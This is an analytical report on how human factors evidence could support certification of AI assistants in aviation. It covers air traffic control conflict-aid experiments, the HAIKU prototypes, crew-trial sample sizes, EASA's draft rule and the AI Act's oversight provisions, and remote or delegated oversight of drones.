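| Noticing | The Air France crew identified the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds; 747 pilots noticed 47 of 48 instrument failures | Strong | HF-31, information about a failure |
| Diagnosing | Four of 13 crews did not identify unreliable airspeed; seven of 16 pilots did not diagnose the skewed heading | Weak | HF-31, cause and effect |
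| Choosing | None of 13 crews used the procedure | Weak, though often without consequences | HF-32, a proposed solution |
| Flying | All 13 crews and all 20 surprised pilots kept or regained control; Air France 447 did not | Usually sound, but surprise degrades it | None directly |

HF-31 and HF-32 therefore address the two weakest steps. On Air France 447, the computers had enough information to display a message such as "Airspeeds unreliable: hold pitch and thrust", which would have covered both objectives. The message would have had to appear within a few seconds at the top of the screen, not fourth in a list of seven, because the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in the first half minute.

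The message would also have had to change with the situation. Half a minute later, the airspeed on the left display was correct and the approaching stall was the main danger. HF-31 concerns system failures, so it does not cover a stall caused by the pilot's own inputs, but it does cover the loss of the stall warning, which stopped because its data had become invalid. The message "Stall warning unavailable: airspeed too low" would have shown that the silence did not mean the aircraft had recovered.

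HF-33 covers flying the aircraft only indirectly, through remedies that the user confirms. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, there may not be time for that confirmation, so EASA could ask for a safe holding action until the user responds. For example, an A330 could keep its wings level and its pitch steady without using airspeed, at least long enough for a surprised pilot to work out what had happened.

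Qantas 72 shows the risk in that idea. Its computers caused the upset by acting automatically on data from the faulty unit. An automatic remedy has to use sources that the failure has not affected, as the autopilot on the Ethiopian 737 MAX also showed. The pilot would also have to be able to override a holding action at once.

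## AI assistants tested with pilots and air traffic controllers

People can reject an assistant's advice before acting on it. A controller who receives bad climb advice can still refuse the climb, whereas the A330 and 737 MAX crews had to deal with what their aircraft had already done. A trial can show how often people reject bad advice only if the assistant is sometimes wrong. The clearest results of this kind come from conventional automation in air traffic control.

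### When a conflict aid fails

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, often 5 nautical miles horizontally. *Ergonomics Considerations in Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution* defines a conflict as a situation that breaks these separation rules. A conflict-detection aid warns the controller of an upcoming conflict, and a conflict-resolution aid also proposes an instruction to prevent it.

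Two simulator experiments published in 2005 tested a detection aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers under "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working by hand.

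Controllers did better on the same task when they had no aid, so the aid itself seems to have made them more likely to miss the conflict. Without this manual comparison, a miss might only mean that the conflict was hard to see.

The aid can still improve safety overall, even if it raises h, the probability that a person misses a wrong output when no alert sounds. As an invented example, suppose controllers working by hand miss 10 of every 100 conflicts. With an aid that detects 99 of the 100, they respond to every warning but have a 40% chance of missing the remaining conflict. On average they now miss 0.4 conflicts per 100 instead of 10, although they are four times as likely to miss any conflict the aid overlooks. An applicant who estimated h from controllers working by hand would use 10% when the correct value was 40%.

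Research on conflict resolution aids is more encouraging. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2016) reports an experiment with 24 participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each participant worked without an aid, with a reliable aid, and with two unreliable versions. The unreliable versions differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict, which suggests that the aid's advice resolved one conflict but led to another.

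Participants performed better and had a lower workload with the aid than without it, even when it was unreliable, and their situation awareness did not fall. According to the paper, these results hold only if the aid's reliability stays above a minimum level.

This does not necessarily contradict the 2005 result. A controller who receives a poor resolution is already looking at the right aircraft because the aid has identified them, but one whose aid misses a conflict may not be looking at either. The 2005 finding also concerns one particular conflict, while the 2016 findings compare whole conditions, in which good advice can offset bad advice.

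### Trust and behaviour

In the 2016 experiment, participants trusted the unreliable aid less, but they depended on it just as much. They may have been right to, since it still helped them. Either way, if controllers report on a questionnaire that they trust an assistant less after it makes a mistake, an applicant can't assume that they will check its next recommendation more carefully.

A US military experiment measured the two separately. Seventeen active-duty aviators did several computer-based tasks with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in questionnaires about trust, while the researchers recorded how long they left the automation on and how often they started it with and without a prompt. Leaving it on longer improved their performance.

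Those records show how people used the aid, which is more relevant than how much they trusted it, but they don't show whether people noticed its failures. An aid that is 90% reliable also fails often enough to give people good reason to stay alert. An aid fit for certification would fail far less often, so its users would get almost no practice at catching its failures.

Wrong advice can also be hard to define. Controllers differ in how they resolve conflicts, and researchers have paid little attention to whether the same controller would resolve a given conflict the same way twice. A controller who rejects a recommended left turn and chooses a descent may simply prefer descents. To measure whether controllers detect wrong advice, a trial needs recommendations that are wrong by any standard, such as ones that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other.

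One research project addressed individual preferences by recording how controllers resolved conflicts by hand, then using those solutions to build the advice of a simulated aid. An applicant could use the same method to measure undue distrust, because a controller who rejects their own earlier solution when the aid suggests it is probably not rejecting it for safety reasons.

### A second view of the traffic

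Controllers can detect an aid's wrong advice more easily when they have evidence from another source. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, combined a conflict-resolution aid with a vertical situation display, which helps controllers see the relative altitudes of aircraft. The two tools improved performance and situation awareness for novices and professional controllers, even when the resolution aid was imperfect.

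*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resolution aid improved controllers' performance in resolving conflicts by 13.7% and lowered their workload by 46.4% compared with manual work. When the aid failed for the first time, the awareness that controllers gained from the vertical display offset the loss of performance by 30%.

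The last figure is the most useful because it concerns the first failure. If it means that the display recovered 30% of the loss, most of the loss remained. For example, a controller whose score would have fallen from 90 to 70 without the display would have scored 76 with it.

The display should help with the wrong climb advice too, because the controller could see the heavy aircraft climbing too slowly towards the crossing traffic. It would help less if it drew the aircraft's future path from the same faulty prediction as the advice, because the path would then match the advice and give the controller a second reason to believe it.

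Establishing a low miss rate for a certified system would take far more participants than these studies had. Two other simulations, with US en-route controllers, had only 12 and 8 participants.

### HAIKU's prototypes

The aids in those experiments were conventional or simulated automation. Research on AI-based assistants is at an earlier stage. In January 2025, a preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* stated that civil aviation did not yet have an AI-based system that shared tasks autonomously with people, negotiated with them and changed priorities on its own initiative. Evidence about such systems therefore had to come from simulators.

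HAIKU, an EU-funded project, developed six use cases for AI in cockpits, air traffic control and airports. For the three on startle, diversion and remote towers, it built prototypes that licensed pilots and controllers could use in realistic simulations. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) gives the EASA level of the first three use cases in the table below. The remote tower assistant's level is inferred from its description, and the wrong outputs in the table are invented.

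| Use case | What the AI does | A possible wrong output | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle support (1B) | Directs a single pilot to the instruments that matter after a sudden event | It points to the engine display when the airspeed is false | The airspeed display, if the pilot still looks at it |
| Diversion support (2B) | Helps a crew choose another airport | It recommends a runway that is too short in the wet | Runway and performance data |
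| Urban air traffic (3A) | Coordinates drones and air taxis under a human overseer | It sends two drones through the same gap | Perhaps nothing in time, as the overseer steps in only when necessary |
| Remote tower assistant (probably Level 2) | Carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them | It treats a runway as clear while an aircraft is still on it | The controller's own view of the runway |

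The startle assistant may be the hardest to check, although it has the lowest AI level of the four. The AI level describes who has authority and does not measure how well the person can use it. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a startle response disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. The pilot would have to judge the assistant's advice during that time. Wrong advice would also direct the pilot's attention away from the instrument that could show the error, so a display of the correct airspeed might not help.

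The diversion assistant gives the crew more opportunities to notice a mistake. It offers three airports, and the pilots can accept the first one, examine the reasons behind all three or work out their own solution. A trial could list an unsuitable airport first and count how many crews respond in each of these ways. If most crews accept the first suggestion when they are busy, the other two choices protect them only when workload is low.

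The remote tower controllers said they would probably use their assistant when their workload was high, but not all the time, partly to avoid losing their own skills. That is sensible, but they would then rely on the assistant when they had the least time to check it. A trial in light traffic would miss the conditions in which they expect to use it. The controllers were also predicting their own behaviour, and a controller who intends to use an assistant selectively may come to depend on it more over several months.

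### What HAIKU has measured so far

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements for designing AI assistants and applies them to the three prototypes. It evaluates whether the requirements gave the design teams new insights and whether the teams found the approach acceptable. Positive results would be useful to designers, but they wouldn't be evidence that pilots or controllers catch wrong advice.

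The safety culture paper provides less direct evidence. Three experts worked through a validated safety culture questionnaire and considered how AI assistants might change the answers. They identified possible harms as well as benefits. This exercise can suggest what to test, but it involved no users, and nobody had to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

According to HAIKU's requirements paper, hazard analysts lack information they need about when a particular AI system is likely to fail, given its type, data and operating context, and about how people and AI fail together. The paper calls complacency a "catch-all term" and says no one can yet predict from a design when it will occur. It suggests studying people and AI in simulations that last months.

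Simulations that long would address a weakness of the controller experiments, which give people little time to form habits with an aid, but they would be expensive. An applicant might learn much the same by having users work with a reliable assistant for several weeks and then inserting one wrong recommendation. Each user can experience a first failure only once, so the trial would still need many users.

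Accountability could also affect the results. The requirements paper describes a double bind for people who work with AI. If following faulty advice leads to an accident, a court may ask why they did not recognise the fault, but if rejecting advice leads to one, the court may ask why they ignored it. A controller who finds it easier to justify following a machine than overruling it has a reason to accept doubtful advice, and a simulator with no legal consequences would not reveal this.

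### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation can help a user catch wrong advice only if it contains something the user can compare with other evidence. Suppose a diversion assistant recommends an airport because the runway is 2,400 metres long, but the crew knows that construction work has closed 800 metres of it. The crew could spot the mistake if the explanation listed the runway length, but not if it gave only "highest overall score". Listing the inputs helps most when the data is wrong or outdated, and less when the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

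The requirements paper similarly recommends that users be able to see what the AI was responding to, in a form they can grasp quickly. This may not help, because a plausible explanation may also make users more willing to accept a wrong answer. The vertical display in the controller experiments is a better model in one respect, because it showed people the traffic itself so they could judge for themselves whether the advice fitted.

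The benefits of confidence displays are uncertain. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on conflict alerts in the cockpit, concluded that the potential benefits of "likelihood alerting", which tells the user how likely a conflict is and not just whether the system has detected one, needed more research. The paper concerns imperfect alerting systems in general, so it does not establish how a neural network's confidence score would affect a pilot.

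Suppose an assistant gives a controller 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the controller has time to check 300. For simplicity, suppose also that checking a wrong recommendation always reveals the error.

| Situation | How the controller uses the checks | Wrong recommendations caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence display | 300 at random | 3 |
| 100 marked "low confidence", including 6 of the 10 errors | All 100 marked, none of the others | 6 |
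| The same display | All 100 marked and 200 of the others | 6.9 |
| 100 marked "low confidence", including only 2 of the 10 errors | All 100 marked, none of the others | 2 |

A good display doubles the number of errors controllers catch, and they catch more if they continue spot checks. A poor display does harm if controllers stop checking the recommendations it leaves unmarked. Even with the good display, a controller who skips the unmarked recommendations has no chance of catching the four confident errors, each of which previously had a 30% chance of being caught.

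The result therefore depends on how many of the model's errors receive a low score and on what people do with the high scores. Developers can count the low-scored errors without users. To measure how people respond to high scores, a trial has to include wrong recommendations that are marked as reliable.

Designers also have to decide how human the assistant should seem. The requirements paper describes research in which people performed better when they knew that a teammate was an AI. Disguising the AI as a person did not improve overall performance and made people less willing to accept its solutions. This supports labelling the assistant as an AI, but it does not establish whether the label helps people recognise a particular wrong answer.

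### A landing sequence analysed before any trial

Designers can look for some of these problems before they have a prototype. Larwood and colleagues at the company Synoptix did this for their hypothetical airport assistant, which recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. An incident in December 2023 inspired the case. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

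Their method starts with a diagram that shows the controller and the assistant as separate loops. Each of them observes, orients, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst then:

1. marks every point at which information passes between the two loops;
2. applies a general list of failures to each of these points;
3. rewrites each failure in terms of the actual task;
4. traces its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

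On AI output, the general list covers whether the output is acceptable, whether the mistakes form a pattern, and how much the output varies when the input stays the same or changes slightly. It also covers how the system handles uncertainty and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of its operating conditions.

Three rows of the resulting table concern the moment when the controller looks at the recommended sequence. The two below cover a sequence that keeps changing and one that takes too long to understand. The third covers a sequence that the controller cannot understand at all. The last column combines remedies that Larwood and colleagues discuss with more specific suggestions for this case.

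| General failure | What it means here | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| The output is unstable | The recommended sequence changes frequently | Hysteresis: change the sequence only when the new one is better by a set margin |
| The user cannot understand the output in time | The recommendation takes too much thought to understand | Make it easier to grasp, for example by showing only the aircraft that move and the reason |

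Suppose one landing sequence causes 41 minutes of total delay and another causes 42. A small change in the wind forecast could reverse their ranking, and the next forecast could reverse it again. With hysteresis, the assistant switches only when the alternative saves at least a set amount, such as three minutes, so the displayed sequence stays the same through these small changes and the controller can act on it.

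The remedy has two drawbacks. The assistant will keep a slightly worse sequence when the improvement is below the margin, which is acceptable for ordinary delays but not for an aircraft short of fuel, so urgent changes would need to bypass the rule. A steady display also hides that the choice was close, which the flicker, though annoying, hinted to the controller. A short note such as "two sequences nearly equal" would preserve that information.

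For the second row, the designer needs a time limit. If the controller has 15 seconds to give an instruction but needs 20 to understand the recommendation, they can only accept it without understanding it or ignore it. Larwood and colleagues call these outcomes misuse and disuse. Early user trials could measure both times using drawings of the screen, without a working AI.

Neither row covers a recommendation that is steady, easy to understand and wrong. An analyst could identify this failure through the question about acceptable output, for example as "the sequence leaves too little space behind a heavy aircraft". But the method does not estimate how often the assistant would make this mistake or how often a controller would catch it.

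Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. This could reveal a controller who accepts everything, but a normal acceptance rate is weak evidence that a controller is catching errors. In the hypothetical example below, two controllers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
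| Correct advice accepted | 980 | 960 |
| Correct advice rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |

Controllers A and B accept the same share of recommendations, although A makes no mistakes and B gets every difficult case wrong. Analysts can only tell them apart by working out afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

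### Support for HF-27, HF-29 and HF-31

HF-27 has the best support. The 2005 experiments show why an applicant should apply HF-27's benchmark of two human team members to each kind of failure as well as to the total. An aid that reduces the total number of missed conflicts could easily meet the benchmark overall while making the conflicts it misses much harder to catch.

This result probably holds for AI-based systems too, but the size of the effect is probably different. Experimenters can choose which conflict a conventional aid misses, but a trained model is more likely to miss conflicts in situations that were rare in its training data, such as an unusual descent around a thunderstorm. Controllers also rarely see those situations, so the person and the model may fail on the same cases. A trial that inserts errors into ordinary traffic could therefore make the team look safer than it is.

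The evidence for HF-29 is less direct. The vertical display helped people after a resolution aid failed, which supports the general aim of giving users opportunities to detect errors. But EASA's methods under HF-29 concentrate on what the user enters and do not include an independent view of the traffic. One of the US simulations came closer to HF-29, with an aid that proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as the controller began to enter a clearance. An advantage of this timing is that the controller has already decided what to do before seeing the advice.

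HF-31 has the weakest support from these experiments. A conflict that an aid misses produces no alert, so the 2005 result cannot show whether a better description of the failure would have helped. The accidents offer stronger support, since crews received alerts that did not identify the cause. To test HF-31 with an AI assistant, researchers could give one group of controllers a specific message, such as "climb predictions unreliable for heavy aircraft", and another group a general caution, then count how many wrong recommendations each group accepts.

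## How an applicant could show compliance, and the draft rule

Counting how many wrong recommendations people accept would be a new kind of evidence in certification. Today, a manufacturer can show that a flight deck suits its crew without meeting any required error rate. Specialists watch a few crews at work, look for problems the design causes, and agree with the authority on which ones need fixing.

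### How compliance works today

For large aeroplanes, the method is in AMC 25.1302, the guidance that accompanies CS 25.1302. Its US counterpart, the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), aims to reduce design-related errors and to help crews detect and manage the rest. An applicant can draw on four kinds of evidence:

- A design description sets out what a control or display does.
- An analysis works something out from the design, such as whether a pilot has time to finish a checklist.
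- In an evaluation, people use a mock-up, prototype or simulator that only partly represents the final product.
- In a test, they use equipment that conforms to the final design.

According to EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the guidance on CS 25.1302, the evidence should be more rigorous when a design is more novel, complex or integrated with other systems. Signs of novelty include new ways for crews to interact with equipment and changes in crew responsibilities, and a Level 2 assistant would probably introduce both.

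EASA also warns against using training to make up for poor design. Authorities used to accept some design features known to contribute to errors, on the assumption that training or procedures would reduce the risk. EASA now considers this often inappropriate. If users tend to accept a system's wrong advice, the applicant would therefore have trouble showing compliance by adding "always cross-check" to the manual.

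More detail on the trials comes from CATA, a group in which the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US authorities agree on common practice for large transport aircraft. With a camera-based landing aid, a trial that follows its guidance might run like this:

1. The designers write a scenario likely to provoke an observable error, such as an approach in low sun on which the aid points to a taxiway.
2. They rehearse it to check that it is realistic.
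3. They tell the crew that the trial assesses the design and not the pilots, but do not reveal the failure.
4. A trained observer records what the pilots do and say, including hesitation and unexpected strategies.
5. The observer then interviews them with neutral questions to find out what they intended.

The authorities do not accept workload ratings or questionnaires that crews fill in by themselves as sufficient evidence, because crews are not aware of all their errors, as with the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that never appeared. The authorities also generally do not accept a single test at the end of development.

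EASA gives credit for evaluations during development, whereas the FAA prefers to reserve the right to evaluate the final version. The FAA's caution makes particular sense for machine learning, because retraining a model can change which approaches it gets wrong. Under the common guidance, early results can count if known differences from the final design do not affect them, and an applicant would have to show this again after retraining.

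### What these methods can settle

An applicant could borrow the methods in AMC 25.1302, although it covers flight decks and so does not apply to a controller's assistant. The table shows how much of each objective those methods would cover.

| Objective | What the methods can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| HF-26, design-related errors | Which errors the interface causes often | Whether rare errors are few enough |
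| HF-27, teamwork | Whether users know who has which task | Whether the team performs as well as two people |
| HF-28, tolerance | Whether input checks, prompts and the error log work | Whether users enter wrong but valid data |
| HF-29 and HF-30, detecting errors and informing the user | Whether readbacks and messages appear and users notice them | Whether users recognise wrong advice |
| HF-31, diagnosis | Whether the system reports the faults that testers introduce | How many other failures it misses |
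| HF-32 and HF-33, solutions | Whether users can carry out the remedies for tested failures | Whether the remedies suit unforeseen failures |
| HF-34, notice of failure logs | Whether the notice appears | Nothing further |

Developers can verify much of HF-28 and all of HF-34 on a test bench. They can also run thousands of simulated failures for HF-31 without crews, although the result depends on how closely those failures resemble real ones.

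Compliance with HF-27 takes much more testing to show. Suppose two controllers together miss 10% of a certain kind of conflict, and one controller with an assistant misses 20%. A trial would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five teams in each group, the applicant could easily find no difference and wrongly conclude that the assistant was as good as a second controller.

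### How many crews a trial needs

CATA sets the minimum at three to five crews for a given set of assessments, including the authority's own crew, and recommends using as many as practicable. To see how little that reveals about a miss rate, suppose the true rate is p and the crews are independent. The chance that all n crews notice the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

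(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The formula gives 28.4 crews for a miss rate of 10% and 298.1 for 1%, hence the earlier figures of 29 and 299.

| Crews, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Allowing for one miss would increase the number of crews the applicant needs to 46 for the 10% limit and 473 for the 1% limit. The applicant would have to plan for that miss before the trial, because adding crews after a disappointing result would invalidate the calculation.

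A good design could also fail the trial. If crews miss 5% of failures, half the 10% limit, there is only a 23% chance that all 29 crews will notice the failure. For a 90% chance of passing with no misses, the true miss rate would have to be no more than about 0.4%. An applicant therefore needs either a much better design than the limit requires or a larger trial that allows some misses.

Three to five crews are still reasonable for the authorities' purpose of finding common problems. If a display misleads three crews in ten, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five crews will be misled, but the chance falls to 5% if it misleads one in a hundred. An applicant can use a small trial to improve the interface but should not use it to support a claim that h, the miss rate for silent failures, is low.

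### Why repeated trials count for less

Only the first failure each crew faces in testing resembles one in service, because after that the crew is looking for the next. If an applicant gave ten crews 30 failures each to save money, it would have ten realistic trials rather than 300.

Crews also differ in skill, so results from the same crew tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. If each crew faces k failures and N is the total number of trials, the trial is worth roughly:

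effective number = N / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With N at 300, k at 30 and ρ at 0.3, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. This correction does not account for crews becoming more alert, so as evidence about first failures the trials are equivalent to fewer than 31.

CATA's rule against briefing crews on the failures helps, but crews may still warn colleagues who fly the same scenario later. Crews also know that a trial is likely to contain something unusual. The applicant could make failures less predictable by including ordinary sessions. If each of 29 crews flew nine ordinary sessions and one with a silent failure, the trial would take 290 sessions.

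When an assessment concerns only one pilot's duties, the applicant may use the same second pilot with every crew. This works for studying how one person uses a display, but not for measuring how often a crew misses a failure, because the second pilot will soon know what to expect and the results will no longer be independent.

### What service can add

The missing evidence may have to come from normal operations. Under ORG-03 in Issue 02, EASA expects organisations to assess safety continuously, using operational data and in-service events. They should use recordings made under EXP-09 to look for trends that could reduce safety margins, and resolve the problems they find. The assessment should use safety-related metrics and include people's own evaluations. ORG-05 adds a way for end users and others to report risks.

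Service data could capture many people's first encounters with a real failure, which simulators struggle to provide. Suppose an assistant gives controllers 2,000 climb recommendations a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Analysts could collect 300 wrong recommendations in 150 days. If these were spread equally across 150 controllers, each would receive two, so half the cases would be first encounters.

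Measuring h this way would make controllers look worse at catching errors than they are, because analysts would find most of the accepted errors but miss many of the rejected ones. If a controller accepts wrong climb advice, radar will show the aircraft climbing too slowly, but if the controller refuses the climb, the aircraft stays level and radar cannot show whether the advice was wrong. Analysts could reduce this bias by checking how the same aircraft climbed later in the flight.

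According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data. If controllers do not see the assistant's output, analysts can measure how often it is wrong and how often a monitor catches the error, but not whether controllers would have noticed it.

Service data arrives after approval, so it cannot justify the value of h that an applicant assumes at the start. A cautious applicant could at first claim no credit for people noticing silent failures, then ask for credit later if the data supports it.

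Access to the data is not guaranteed. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), states that pilots consent to flight data monitoring on the understanding that the data stays confidential and is used only for safety monitoring and investigation. Moving the data outside the programme requires their specific consent. A manufacturer that planned to meet ORG-03 with airline data would therefore need to agree terms with pilots before the system entered service.

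### The draft rule

EASA's draft rule, NPA 2025-07, would regulate much of what the concept paper covers. EASA's web page for the draft gives only an outline. The draft responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amends EASA's founding regulation so that aviation rules take these requirements into account.

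Article 14, on human oversight, is the closest to the nine objectives. The people who oversee a system should be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The second item addresses the problem that HF-28 and HF-29 largely miss, but people who are aware of automation bias can still accept wrong advice. In the earlier experiments, instructions to verify the automation did not prevent this. The fourth item has a similar limit, since someone who sees no reason to doubt an output will not override it. An applicant could give users every ability on the list, and h could still be high.

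EASA gives more detail on the draft in Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*. Explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. Organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, which sounds much like ORG-03. Like Issue 02, the draft limits criticality and rules out learning during operation.

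The available detail on errors and failures is second-hand. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, provision DS.AI.170 on human-centred design includes explainability, shared situation awareness, task allocation and error management. The summary does not list failure management there, but a short overview could easily leave it out. Applicants should check the draft's wording before deciding that HF-31 to HF-34 have no equivalent.

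Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second proposal, which would apply the draft to individual aviation domains, for 2026. The EASA terms of reference list the regulations to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations, controller licensing and air traffic management. The second proposal was not among the recent AI deliverables that EASA listed for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. It could slip into 2027, the last year of the consolidation phase shown in Waller's slides. Until it appears, the maker of an assistant for controllers won't know exactly how the generic requirements will fit into the rules for control centres.

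### How far to rely on the human

ECA and IFALPA want AI to support people and never to decide for them. In their view, an AI-based system should offer a pilot options rather than a fixed outcome, explain how it selected them and show its confidence in each. The pilot should choose whether to act and should be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. IFALPA also says pilots should be able to instantly disengage any automated system that influences an aircraft's flight path.

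Their main reason is accountability. As long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff answer for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. If a system shared the decision, responsibility could become unclear, and people might choose the action that best protected them from blame. The associations also argue that people are better at handling unpredictable situations, and that an AI-based system may output a fabricated answer without warning the user.

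The joint paper extends several of these demands to controllers, who should be able to audit, adjust and challenge AI output. But it still presents the pilots' view, and a controllers' association might set different priorities. A controller handling ten aircraft may have less use for three options with explanations than a crew choosing a diversion airport.

The pilots' position conflicts with EASA's framework on two points. In Halldale's article, ECA cautions against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, whereas Level 2B depends on AI having partial authority. The associations also consider "black box" systems unsuitable for such work. EASA would prefer these systems to be explainable, but SRM-01 and SRM-02 allow for a partly explainable system with an extra layer of protection.

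The pilots are right that a person needs authority to correct a machine, but authority does little against silent failures, because a pilot with full authority can still approve a landing on a taxiway. The associations partly recognise this, since they also warn of over-reliance and want "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what a system can do. They rely mainly on transparency and training to achieve it, but the evidence that these are enough is weak.

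Manufacturers have to predict what crews will do before an aircraft enters service, so they depend on assumptions about people. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023), in a report on the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents, made 15 recommendations under 12 topics, including assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* adds that current industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for selecting those pilots. A test pilot who knows the system well may catch a failure that a line pilot would miss.

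The argument is sharpest where technology might replace a pilot. Extended minimum-crew operations would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that ECA welcomed independent research supporting its concerns, called the push for such operations commercially driven, and said that new cockpit technology should complement the crew, not replace part of it. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence on HF-27's benchmark of two human team members, although it does not make a design unsafe.

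EASA's position lies between these. It accepts that people will supervise AI, but it also wants alerting, override and recovery to work in practice. It may also begin to give credit for safety benefits. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal in Issue 03 under which an AI-based system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within firm limits. Before granting that credit to a conflict-detection aid, EASA should ask for results on the conflicts the aid overlooks as well as overall results, as with HF-27's benchmark.

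### Level 3: when the user is remote or absent

At Level 3, EASA expects the end user to be remote or not present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Developers of smaller drones may want answers sooner.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 describes two substitutes for continuous supervision, both intended to satisfy Article 14. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person.

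With remote oversight, nobody checks the output until an alert sounds, so h is 1 by design. The hazard calculation becomes:

hazard rate = r × [m + (1 − m) × a]

With the earlier values of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for r and 10⁻⁷ for the limit, m (the monitor's misses) and a (alerts on which the person fails to act) must sum to no more than about 10⁻³. If the applicant split this equally between m and a, it would need about 6,000 independent alerts with no failed responses to support the value of a at 95% confidence.

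Remote operators may also have to handle several alerts at once. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, each drone raises an alert every 50 hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. If the alerts are independent, there is about a 2% chance that another will arrive while the operator is resolving one. But if someone jams satellite navigation in the area, all 20 drones could raise an alert within seconds. The drones would then need a safe action they can take without waiting for the operator, such as landing in a place chosen in advance.

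Delegated oversight removes the problem of human attention but introduces the risk that the oversight system will miss the same errors as the first monitor. If the first monitor misses 1% of wrong outputs and the oversight system misses 1% of those, the pair misses one in 10,000. If both use the same camera and the oversight system misses half of what the monitor misses, the pair misses one in 200, which is 50 times worse. A watchful person is useful largely because they can check something the machine did not use, so an oversight system that replaces them needs its own source of evidence.

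The nine objectives would also need to apply to different people. At Level 3A, HF-31 could still apply to a remote operator, who needs to know which drone has failed and how long there is to act. HF-28 and HF-29 could help stop that operator from ending the wrong drone's flight. At Level 3B, nobody is there to confirm a solution under HF-33, so the designers must decide in advance which action the system may take. The remaining errors will come mostly from the people who plan and maintain the operation. If a planner enters the wrong flight boundary, a check needs to catch it before launch, because no one will be watching when the drone reaches it.
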